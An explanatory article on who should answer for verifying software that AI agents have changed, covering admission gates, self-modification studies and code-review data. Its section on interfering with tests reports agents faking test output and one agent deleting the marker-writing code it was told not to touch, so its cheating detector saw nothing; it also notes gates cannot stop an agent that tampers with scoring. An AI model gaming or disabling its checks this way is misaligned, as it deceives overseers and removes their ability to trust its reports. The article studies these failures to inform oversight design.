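# Who should be accountable for verifying AI-modified software: developers, operators or independent auditors

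## What is AI-modified software, and what does it mean to verify it?

AI-modified software is software that an AI system, or a further round of training, has changed since someone last checked it. The change may sit in the program's code, in the written instructions that an AI agent follows, in the notes the agent keeps from earlier work, or in the model underneath. (An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, editing files and running tools as it goes.)

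Changing software after release was risky well before AI agents did it. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, includes an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Software failures accounted for 242 of them, and 192 of those (79%) were caused by defects introduced when the software was changed after the product first shipped. Recalls only count the changes that went badly, so the 79% figure isn't the probability that a given change will fail.

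An AI agent can now change software without an engineer reading the change. Somebody still has to decide whether the changed system is fit for use, and answer for that decision. The candidates are the developer, which builds and supplies the software; the operator, which puts it to use; and an independent auditor, a person or body outside both that examines the system, or how people manage it, and reports a conclusion.

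### A hospital alarm

Take an invented case. A hospital buys software that reads bedside monitors and decides when to alert a nurse. The version it accepted sounds an alert when a patient's blood oxygen stays below 90% for ten seconds. Nurses complain of false alarms, mostly from finger sensors that slip. The supplier passes the complaint to its AI coding agent, and the agent rewrites the rule: alert after thirty seconds below 90%, or at once below 80%. Every test the supplier has still passes. But one ward looks after patients on opioid painkillers after surgery, and some of them dip to 86% for twenty seconds, recover, and dip again. The old rule caught each of those dips. Under the new one, no nurse hears about them. (The thresholds are made up and have no clinical standing.)

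Here the supplier is the developer and the hospital is the operator. The company whose language model drives the supplier's agent is the model provider, and it may never have heard of the hospital. If the supplier or the hospital brings in an outside laboratory to examine the new rule, the laboratory is the independent auditor.

### Three kinds of change

The agent that rewrote the alarm rule edited an ordinary program. It could also have changed itself, for example by saving a note that this customer prefers fewer alerts, which would influence every rule it wrote afterwards. Self-modification is a change an AI system makes to itself that affects how it acts later. Separately, the model provider could have retrained or replaced the model without anyone at the supplier or the hospital changing anything.

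| Change | Who starts it | Who can see it | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coding agent edits a program | Usually an engineer, with a request | The developer, line by line; the operator often sees only the finished product | Yes, from the version history |
| An agent rewrites its own instructions, tools or code | The agent, sometimes in the middle of other work | Anyone with access to the files | The text, yes; the behaviour may not follow |
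| An agent adds to its memory | The agent | Anyone with access can read the notes, but not how much they will sway it | Only with a saved copy |
| Someone retrains or replaces the model | Usually the model provider | The provider; everyone else sees only behaviour | Only while the old model is still available |

Restoring an old version brings back the code but not the alerts that nurses missed in the meantime. When software modifies itself, restoring the old version may not even fully restore its old behavior. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this on a small scale with an agent running on gpt-4.1-mini. The agent began with a self-description that encouraged careful, hedged reasoning. Tallam replaced it with one that encouraged quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under it, and then restored the original text but kept the memories. A second model scored how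 decisive the agent's answers to five workplace dilemmas were. The score was 2.0 under the original text, 7.0 after the edit with memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift survived ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68).

That experiment tested one small model on five tasks, with a model as judge. In a follow-up with two other models, the answers again did not return to what they had been at the start. But Tallam points out that any extra text in front of a model can change its answers, and neither experiment included a run that both restored the instructions and cleared the memory. The number therefore deserves little weight. There is better support for the practical lesson that anyone who wants to undo a self-modification needs a saved copy of the agent's memory as well as its instructions.

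Tallam also offers a rough score for how hard a part of an agent is to govern. It multiplies how often the part changes by how strongly it affects behaviour and how hard it is to reverse, then divides by how easily people can observe it. Tallam's illustrative inputs, which are guesses rather than measurements, give scores of 0.02 for an agent's instructions, 0.61 for its memory and 0.90 for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The instructions change most often but score lowest, because anyone can read them and restore the earlier version.

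Changes by the model provider are the hardest for an operator to notice. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models play a venture investor and repeated the exercise over 13 months. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Facchini separates "version drift", where the provider keeps the model but changes how it is served (for example, a safety filter or default setting), from "product drift", where the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Providers gave anywhere from no notice to six months. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own machines avoids this problem because it decides when the model changes.

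### Why old test results stop applying

A test result describes one version of a system. Engineers call the last version that somebody checked the baseline, and they compare changes against it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a definition of *baseline* as a formally approved version "fixed at a specific time". NIST adds that people may change a baseline configuration only through change control procedures. The hospital's baseline is the version it accepted, which should include the alarm rule, its settings and any model it relies on, so a hospital that records only the product's version number has no baseline for the model.

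Test results from before a change describe the earlier version of the system. How many of them still apply depends on what the change could have affected, which is hard to judge from its size. The section of FDA's guidance titled *Software Validation After a Change* notes that a small local edit may have a large effect on the whole system. Even after a small change, the developer must therefore re-establish that the software is valid, first by analysing the change and how far its effects reach, then by re-testing the unedited parts that it might have harmed. (Later FDA guidance replaces only Section 6 of the document, so this passage still applies.) When a program is edited, an engineer can at least trace which parts of the code depend on the altered lines. The effects of a new model can't be traced this way, so any behaviour that depends on the model is open to doubt.

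A regression occurs when a change breaks something that worked before. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, count one whenever a test that passed before a change fails after it. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of twenty requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects, with every request building on the code left by the previous one. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the agent, a later request broke a test that had passed, usually a test of something the same agent had built earlier. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code. The baseline for verifying a change therefore has to be the last version someone checked, not merely the latest one.

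Keeping the baseline also helps identify what caused a failure. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which describes a codebase that agents continuously improve, sorts failures by running the same test on the version from before the change. If the old version also fails, the cause is in the environment, such as a dead network connection. If only the new version fails, the change caused a regression. The project's claim of "zero regressions" covers only regressions that its automated check detects.

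Software can pass all its tests and still have problems that no test checks for. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) follows successive releases of a coding agent, two of which raised the amount of text the model processed by 139% and 182%. Both releases passed every automated check. The project had more than 300 tests of whether the software ran correctly, but none of how well or how efficiently the agent did its job. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case. In April 2026 the company added a line to its coding agent's standing instructions, telling it to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, but a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it. People made that change, not an AI system, but the tests would have had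 the same gap either way.

In the alarm case, for example, no test covered repeated short dips, so nothing regressed by the countable definition, even though the ward lost a working alarm.

### Checking, answering and paying

Verification means gathering evidence that a changed system meets stated requirements, including fitness for its actual use. In FDA's terms, a manufacturer *verifies* that software meets its specification and *validates* it for its intended use. The distinction matters even where one word covers both, because an engineer could prove that the agent coded the thirty-second rule correctly without anyone having asked whether thirty seconds suits patients on opioids.

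Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator or superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition works well in other settings, and Facchini applies it to companies that use AI.

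Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. A supplier that posts its test results on a website is being transparent, but Bovens doesn't count that as accountability because no particular body is there to question the supplier and judge its answer. Control is also different, since the hospital can switch the software off without the supplier ever explaining itself. Accountability also requires that the supplier could face consequences, though the body judging it need not impose any.

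Bovens counts auditors among the forums because they examine other people's conduct, and notes that public audit offices can usually expose mismanagement but must leave it to others to enforce a remedy. An auditor of AI-modified software would be a forum for the developer in the same way. Somebody has to arrange separately for the auditor's own conclusion to be open to question.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and it doesn't always fall on whoever is accountable. For example, an engineer may have to justify the new alarm rule to a manager without owing the patient anything, while an insurer may owe the patient a large sum despite having no decision to justify.

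Checking can be separate from both. FDA's guidance deals with device makers that build on software from another company, which may not be directly responsible for complying with FDA's rules. The device maker must then assess whether the other company's work was adequate, decide what further effort the device needs, and answer for the result, even when the other company did most of the testing. Similarly, the hospital could hire a laboratory to replay a thousand nights of recordings through the new rule, but its own managers would still have to answer the regulator's questions.

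Such arrangements risk what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When a decision passes through many people, outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. One remedy is to hold an organisation to account as a whole, without first finding the guilty individual, but this works less well when the people involved belong to four organisations.

### One company, several roles

Companies rarely have only one role. Anthropic supplies the Claude models and also builds the coding agent whose instructions it had to revert, so it is both model provider and developer. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from a software industry group, gives the example of a cybersecurity company that develops AI software to monitor network traffic and also uses it on its own systems, making it both developer and operator. Roles can also change after the sale. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability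 Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report from a US government agency, notes that an organisation that fine-tunes a model it bought (trains it further on its own data) is acting as a downstream developer. If the hospital fine-tuned a model in the alarm software on its own patients' records, it would be the developer of that change, even if the contract called it something else.

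A company's role depends on what it did to the particular system. The independent auditor is the exception because it must be separate from both the developer and the operator. A supplier's internal test team doesn't qualify, however good it is. Legal texts divide the roles differently, and EU law attaches its own consequences to the terms "provider" and "deployer".

### Four tests for each candidate

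The developer, the operator and the auditor can each face the same four tests.

**Knowledge.** One test of a candidate for accountability is whether it knows what changed and how people use the software. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find that no single party knows everything relevant. The company that trained a model knows its limits and common failures but not its eventual uses, while the organisation using it knows the uses but may not know the limits. BSA makes the same distinction. Readers might be wary of both sources, because BSA's members would benefit if duties fell on their customers, and Microsoft funded the project behind Reed's paper. However, NTIA reports much the same division from public comments on both sides of the argument.

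**Control** is the candidate's ability to block, alter or reverse the change. Reed and colleagues cite earlier legal work holding that responsibility makes sense only when the same party has both knowledge and control at the same time. The supplier controls the alarm rule but has never seen the opioid ward.

A candidate's **incentive to check honestly** depends on what it gains or loses by finding a fault. Liability should strengthen this incentive, but sometimes it weakens it. Reed and colleagues observe that a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance, whereas one that monitors closely loses that excuse and takes on a duty to intervene. A supplier whose lawyers understand this may prefer not to replay those thousand nights.

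One consideration in choosing who should be accountable is whether a court or regulator can reach that party and whether it has the money or insurance to cover the harm. A laboratory might understand the alarm rule better than anyone but earn only a modest fee for its assessment, so a judgment against it would compensate very few patients. A large hospital might well have the money but never have seen the code.

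## Can an AI system check its own changes?

Developers, operators and auditors would all have less to do if the AI system that made a change could also check it. An agent that judges its own work is easy to fool, so researchers have tried giving the check to a separate program that the agent cannot edit. The agent proposes a change to itself, and this program, called an admission gate, tests the change and keeps or discards it. Admission gates prevent a good deal of damage, but only to things that somebody chose to measure.

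### How an admission gate works

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate for the written rules that an agent follows. The underlying model never changes. The process runs like this:

1. After each turn, a scoring service rates the agent's work from 0 to 1 for task completion and coherence. It looks for a stall (no real gain over ten readings while the best score is still below 0.5) or a drop of more than 0.15 from the best score so far. A single low score doesn't count, because a long task that is half finished looks much like a failing one.
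2. If there is a stall or a drop, the service also scores whether the agent used the right tools in the right way. If that score is poor too, the system saves the session for later replay and posts a notice.
3. The agent reads the notice, looks at what went wrong and writes a rule to prevent it, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action".
4. The gate replays saved sessions with the new rule in force and compares the new scores with the ones recorded originally.

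Each round replays up to three sessions that show the failure and up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions in which the agent scored well on some measure. The gate keeps the new rule if the target score rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failure session and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

Suppose a new rule raises the target score from 0.40 to 0.55 but lowers a protected case from 0.90 to 0.80. The gain of 0.15 is three times what the gate requires, but the loss of 0.10 is over the limit. The gate therefore rejects the rule, and would do so no matter how large the gain. If the protected case had fallen only to 0.86, the gate would have kept the rule.

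The agent can't edit the scoring service, the gate, the saved sessions or the record of past decisions. However, a new rule can affect the agent's behaviour during its trial, because otherwise there would be nothing to measure. The gate therefore controls only which rules are kept, and the agent may use a rule that is later rejected. This matters little for a rule about file names, but a hospital would want any trial of an alarm rule to run on recordings rather than patients.

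### What the gate caught

Tayebati and colleagues ran 16 matched pairs of agents, one for each combination of four models and four sets of tasks (everyday work in apps, command-line work, and customer service for an airline and for a shop). One agent in each pair had the self-modification loop and the gate, and the other had neither. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate kept 1,244 and rejected 1,062.

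Replay determined the outcome in 803 of those cases, with 420 rules kept and 383 rejected. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) improved on the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. In one case, the task completion score fell by 0.60. The other 172 rejected rules did not improve on the failure they targeted.

The 55% is a share of rejections only. The same 211 cases make up about 26% of the 803 rules that replay decided, and 9% of everything the agents proposed. The 9% understates the problem, because most of the other proposals never went through a test that could have found such damage.

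The true rate could be higher, because the gate replays at most two protected cases and doesn't pick them for relevance to the new rule. It could also be lower, because agents behave differently from one run to the next, and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a repeated replay would give the same verdict. The comparison also uses the score from when the system saved the session, so a drop might come from another rule the gate had admitted since then.

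Even with that uncertainty, the result is strong evidence against the simplest kind of self-checking, in which an agent retries the task it failed and keeps the change if it now succeeds. Based on the replay evidence, an agent using this check would have kept all 211 harmful rules.

Whether the gate makes agents better overall is less clear. Average task scores were higher with the loop and gate in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were large enough to rule out chance with any confidence. In the larger of those two, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. There was also no run in which agents kept their rules without passing the gate first, so the effect of the gate can't be separated from the effect of having rules at all. The loop and gate together cost 1.72 times as much as running the plain agent and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

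### Where the gate is weak

Some sessions can't be replayed. Testing one rule on the command-line tasks, for example, would have meant rebuilding the whole working environment. The gate instead monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. This fallback has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. If there is no earlier record, it uses an earlier failure rate of 100%, so a rule can pass even when the failure recurs in two of the three sessions. All four command-line runs relied on the fallback, and the gate rejected no rules in them.

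Another weakness appears as rules accumulate. In one run on the app tasks, the agent with the gate was slightly ahead of its plain counterpart over the first quarter of the tasks (by 0.017) and slightly behind over the last quarter (by 0.016). Over the same period, its active rules grew from about 13 to about 70, all of which had passed the gate. The rules may have conflicted with each other or crowded the text the model had to work through; the data don't distinguish the two.

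Tayebati and colleagues had a second check for this, which replays all the saved sessions under all the current rules. But it tests for a drop of 0.05 in a single session, and this loss was small and spread over many tasks. To catch it, someone would have to compare the whole agent with its baseline from time to time, on tasks that the gate doesn't use.

The study also assumes that the agent isn't adversarial. The gate has no defence against an agent that stores its new behaviour somewhere else or interferes with the scoring.

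### Passing by luck

A gate that tests enough changes will eventually pass a bad one by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, about five out of every hundred useless changes will get through. This is a practical problem because agents can propose many changes with very little effort.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, proposes an error budget: a fixed limit on the chance of ever admitting a bad change, however many changes the agent proposes. Each test spends part of the budget. The *k*-th test may spend

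budget ÷ (3.39 × *k* × (ln(*k* + 1))²)

These shares shrink fast enough that they add up to no more than the budget, even if the tests never end. Using 2 in place of 3.39 would look just as reasonable, but the shares would then add up to 69% more than the budget. With a total budget of 5%, the first test may use about 3.1%, the second 0.6%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0007%. A late change therefore needs much stronger evidence than an early one.

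For each test, the gate runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks with the same random seeds. It then calculates a cautious lower estimate of the improvement, reduced further in case the change alters the agent's working conditions. The gate admits the change if this estimate is no worse than a small loss fixed in advance. "Anytime-valid" means that the statistics remain correct even if the system checks the results after every round and stops at any point, a practice that would invalidate an ordinary significance test. Every round produces a certificate that would be useful to an auditor because it records the decision, the budget used and the measurements behind the decision.

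The certificate guarantees less than it might appear to. Sengupta notes that each statistical component has a published proof but the combination does not. The published results mostly assume that the data come from outside the system, whereas here the agent generates the proposals and influences the data used to judge them. The allowance for changed conditions also depends on knowing how strongly a change affects those conditions.

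The gate has also had little practical testing. Sengupta left it out of the live software-repair runs because it took too long. Those runs did show gains (the strongest model went from solving 29 of 52 tasks to solving 34), but other parts of the system produced them, and each result comes from a single run.

### Interfering with the test

The *Gödel machine*, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with test scores. Its system begins with one coding agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent examines its own results, chooses a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then scores the new agent on a set of programming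 tasks.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to fix, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. With a different model, the same agent scored 59.5% and the original agent 19.0%, so the improvement wasn't limited to one model.

The archive accepts any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This rule suits a search, because a poor agent sometimes has an excellent descendant and nobody is relying on the agents in the archive, but it would be a bad rule for software in use.

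Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes faked its tests. Instead of running them, it wrote text that looked like test output, including six passing tests and a running time. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these results stayed in the agent's log, so the agent later treated its changes as if they had passed.

The researchers then tried to get the system to fix the problem itself. They added code that wrote a marker into the log whenever the agent used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool instead of using one, and the agent lost points. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed not to change that code. The detector then had no markers to find,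 so it reported no faking even though the problem remained.

According to NIST, researchers have long known about this kind of loophole-finding. This case is useful because its researchers had taken precautions. After noticing that the agent cheated more often when it could see the detector's code, they hid that code from it. This wasn't enough, because the detector relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. A gate is separate only if the agent cannot alter either the test or the records the test depends on. People discovered the cheating by reading the full history of code changes, which the system had kept.

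The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure for choosing and keeping agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two less restricted systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, let the agent edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a third, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a job. Both features make it harder to be sure that an agent can't edit its own test, though neither means that it can.

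One response is to prevent programs from bypassing the gate. *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* (McCann, 2026) describes a programming language, made by McCann's own company, in which a program can write or alter other programs but can't run them unless they pass an inspection. The inspection checks what the new program would be allowed to do, which models it would call and roughly what it would cost. In one example, an agent that isn't confident in its answers proposes replacing its model with a stronger one, and the inspection confirms that the new model is on the approved list. McCann acknowledges that no inspection of this kind can determine whether the program will behave well. The thirty-second alarm rule would pass because it needs no new permissions.

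### Review by other models

Another approach is to have several AI models review each change before the system adopts it. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code, tools and prompts under this kind of review. The software first runs simple automatic checks and takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed change. A panel of models then reviews the change against a written set of principles. Afterwards, the software checks the fingerprint again to confirm that nobody altered the change during the review. If too few reviewers respond, the change can't get a clean pass.

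By 6 August 2026, a deployed agent named Hope had been running for 161 days, and 1,522 of its attempts to edit itself had gone to review. Reviewers had recently been blocking 63.5% of such attempts. That rate might mean that the reviewers are careful, that the agent writes poor changes, or that the reviewers object to harmless ones. It's hard to interpret because Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many of the blocked or approved changes were faulty. Ouroboros's high benchmark scores don't help interpret it either, because they come from frozen copies that weren't modifying themselves.

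Two incidents suggest some caution. People talking to Hope in public channels, not the agent itself, noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice. Hope also rewrote the code that chooses which files go into its deeper self-reviews, after those reviews began failing because they contained too much text. The repair was probably sensible, but it gave Hope some influence over what a reviewer would see.

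The value of a panel depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one fault in five. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same fault less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they have the same blind spots, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. It is worse still if the reviewers share the author's blind spots, because the faults the author missed are the ones most likely to remain in the software.

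Razzhigaev and colleagues concede that AI reviewers can share blind spots with the agent, but they didn't measure how often this happens. The other experiments offer only indirect evidence. In the Self-Healing Harness, the AI judges that scored the agent's work at first marked it down for harmless steps, such as reading its own notices. Tayebati and colleagues found that the judge blamed such a step in 14% of the explanations they sampled. Better instructions to the judges reduced that to 0.17%. This shows that AI checkers can repeat the same mistake, in which case asking them again doesn't help, but it doesn't show that the AI systems that write the changes make the same mistakes as the checkers.

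A direct test would be to collect changes with known faults, written by several models, and have each model review all of them. If models miss more faults in their own work than in equally difficult work by others, they are repeating their errors when they review. Until an organisation has this evidence about the models it uses, it shouldn't count three approvals from them as three independent checks. The same applies to companies that use AI models to review ordinary code.

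Running the code is a better check than asking for opinions about it. In an example from Sengupta, about half of the edits that a group of models proposed could not be applied to the program. The models appeared to be copying stray symbols from the bug report, so the system tried removing the symbols from 34 failed edits. This fixed none of them, because most were aimed at code that an earlier change had already replaced. A reviewer who found the first explanation plausible would have approved a useless repair.

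But tests can also contain their author's errors. Sengupta has models write tests from the bug report alone and keeps a test only if it fails on the unrepaired program, which shows that it detects something. A separate set of tests, hidden until the end, shows whether the repair worked. This works well where such a set exists, but without one, a model that misunderstands the bug report could write a test and a repair that agree with each other and are both wrong.

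### What people still have to decide

Each of these systems depends on choices that its designers made beforehand.

| System | What counts as better | What must not get worse | How much error is acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Healing Harness (Tayebati and colleagues) | Scores for task completion, coherence and use of tools, or a direct check of the outcome | Scores in the replayed sessions, including at most two protected cases per round | Any loss smaller than 0.05 |
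| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues) | The share of programming tasks solved | The ability to edit code | No limit for entry to the archive |
| Ouroboros (Razzhigaev and colleagues) | The reviewers' judgement, guided by written principles | Whatever the reviewers notice | No stated error rate |
| Error-budget gate (Sengupta) | Reward on a chosen set of tasks | Reward on the same tasks | A fixed total risk, plus a small permitted loss |

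Somebody has to decide what a gate should measure. The nurses in the alarm case complained about false alarms, so a supplier might well build a gate that counts them. The thirty-second rule would do very well on that measure. Somebody has to decide that missed dips in blood oxygen matter too, and how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one dip.

The Self-Healing Harness takes its protected cases from saved sessions in which something went wrong, so a task that has always gone well may never be included. The old alarm rule caught every short dip on the opioid ward, so the harness might have no recording from that ward to protect. Even if it had one, a gate that picked two recordings at random from 200 would replay it only 1% of the time. Someone who knew that the ward was high-risk could insist that the gate replay that recording every time.

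Tayebati and colleagues set the tolerable error at 0.05 for every task and didn't test other values. Suppose the score is the share of dangerous dips that set off an alert. A fall from 0.98 to 0.94 would be within the margin, but missed dips would triple from two in a hundred to six. Statistics can't settle whether that is acceptable, because it depends on what happens to a patient when nobody comes.

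An AI system could help with all of this, for example by reading incident reports and suggesting cases to protect, or by estimating the downsides of a looser margin. But if its suggestions took effect without anyone's approval, it could weaken its own test, much as the agent did when it removed the markers. Adding a second gate to check changes to the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second gate would need its own requirements, protected cases and margin. Zhang and colleagues suggest that part of a self-improving system should be unmodifiable, so that this part can evaluate and halt the rest. Someone still has to write that part and answer for what it leaves out, and in the alarm case the supplier's engineers are the first people in a position to do so.

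## How well do developers check changes made by AI?

A developer has the source code, the tests, the change history and the power to stop a release. Operators and auditors don't normally start with all of these. If an agent's change breaks something, the developer can find the lines that caused the problem and restore the old version, perhaps before most customers notice.

Developers rely heavily on code review. An engineer, or an agent working for one, submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read, question and approve before it joins the main code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites earlier findings that participation in review predicts defects after release, and that reviewers struggle most with understanding the change.

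The case against relying on developers is that they gain from shipping quickly and judge their own work. Careful review delays a release to prevent a fault that may never appear, or that may hurt customers before it hurts the developer. Developers also decide how much review is enough, and customers rarely find out when that standard changes.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output as the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the main code per engineer per month. It paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's engineers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024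 to April 2026.

Engineers who adopted AI early were already much more productive than the rest, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The study instead compared the change in each engineer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when an engineer started using AI and kept rising with use. The main estimate is that, at the level of use in April 2026, AI had multiplied an engineer's output by 1.46. The company's raw average rose by more, from 21.2 pull requests per active engineer per month in early 2025 to 44.3, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

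The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review on average. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. By the end, at least half of all pull requests must therefore have had both kinds of review, but up to 32% may have had only an AI reviewer.

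The human review that remained also became thinner. Reviewers had left written comments on about 39% of pull requests, and by the end they did so on about 21%. Throughout, they approved roughly half of all pull requests without writing anything. Because the total tripled, these percentages hide how much the numbers changed:

| What people did with a change | Per 100 changes at the start | Per 310 changes at the end |
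| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. This is a rough calculation that assumes the figures behind it all cover the same months.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add. Reviewers of AI-authored changes seem to have taken them seriously. After the company set its target, those changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same engineers, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The company kept pace by sending a smaller share of changes through this slow human review. Late in the study, it began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

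That could be a sensible policy if it saves human attention for the riskiest changes. Whether it was sensible here depends on how many faults the AI reviewers caught, which He and colleagues didn't measure. An AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of faults as the agent that wrote the code.

The study covered one company that was unusually keen on AI, and it didn't randomly assign engineers to use the tools. Estimates of the productivity gain vary a good deal with the statistical method. The fall in human review is a simple count, so it doesn't depend on the method, but without a comparison company the study can't show how much of the fall the target caused.

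### Why steady merge and revert rates don't show steady quality

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These figures are weak evidence that quality held up, though neither suggests that it collapsed.

The merge rate measures how many changes get through review, so if review becomes more lenient, the rate can hold steady while the changes get worse. A steady merge rate is therefore weak evidence of steady quality in a period when the company was changing how it reviewed.

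The revert rate can also mislead, because it can fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, an engineer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Suppose a team used to open 1,000 pull requests a year, 20 of which were reverts. It now opens 1,800, of which 28 are reverts. The revert rate has fallen from 2.0% to 1.6%, although eight more changes went wrong badly enough for someone to undo them. The rate is a fair measure of a typical change, but users are affected by the total number of faulty changes.

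A revert also happens only if somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. The thirty-second alarm rule might never lead to a revert, because nobody at the supplier would see the dips that the nurses missed.

Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Engineers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced; the data don't show which. He and colleagues checked whether engineers soon had to repair their AI-authored changes. Within a week of merging one, an engineer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store of a project's code and its history) than after merging another change. But the engineer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. Once the analysis allowed for engineers being busier, the difference in bug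 fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. This test only catches repairs by the same engineer within a week or two.

He and his colleagues seem right to conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and that they can't rule out slower problems such as code becoming harder to maintain.

With modest effort, a developer could find out more by having experienced engineers thoroughly check a random sample of the changes that only an AI reviewed. If 2% of those changes had a serious fault, and the engineers recognised every such fault they saw, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). He et al. also recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review, and how deeply, alongside any target for output.

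### Open-source projects kept reviewing

Human review doesn't have to decline when developers start using AI. Bodkin and colleagues examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. In both periods, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI.

The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of AI, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights repositories by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes. A few very busy repositories probably produced the gap, so it's poor evidence that reviewers generally neglect changes made by AI.

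Volume seems to matter more. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts produced 4.7% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15.2% by spring 2026. The share of their changes that a human reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only repositories that were active throughout. The researchers picked these accounts by volume and didn't check whether they used AI.

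Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI, and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention, which is plausible, but the rate also falls if changes get longer and the number of comments on each stays the same. Five comments work out to 25 per thousand lines on a 200-line change and 10 per thousand on a 500-line change.

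Many AI tools leave no trace in a project's history, so the group with "no sign of AI" contains some AI-written code. Public projects may also differ from companies, where managers can set targets and change the approval rules for everyone. Still, human review in these projects stayed at about 80% of ordinary changes while the rate at He's company fell to 68%, which suggests that the company's decline was partly a choice.

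Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-authored changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. About 61% said they require more evidence for AI-authored ones. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one.

The survey relies on respondents' own accounts of their habits, though these fit the extra comments and longer review times at He's company. It covers only what reviewers do when a change reaches them, so it can't show how many changes never reach a reviewer.

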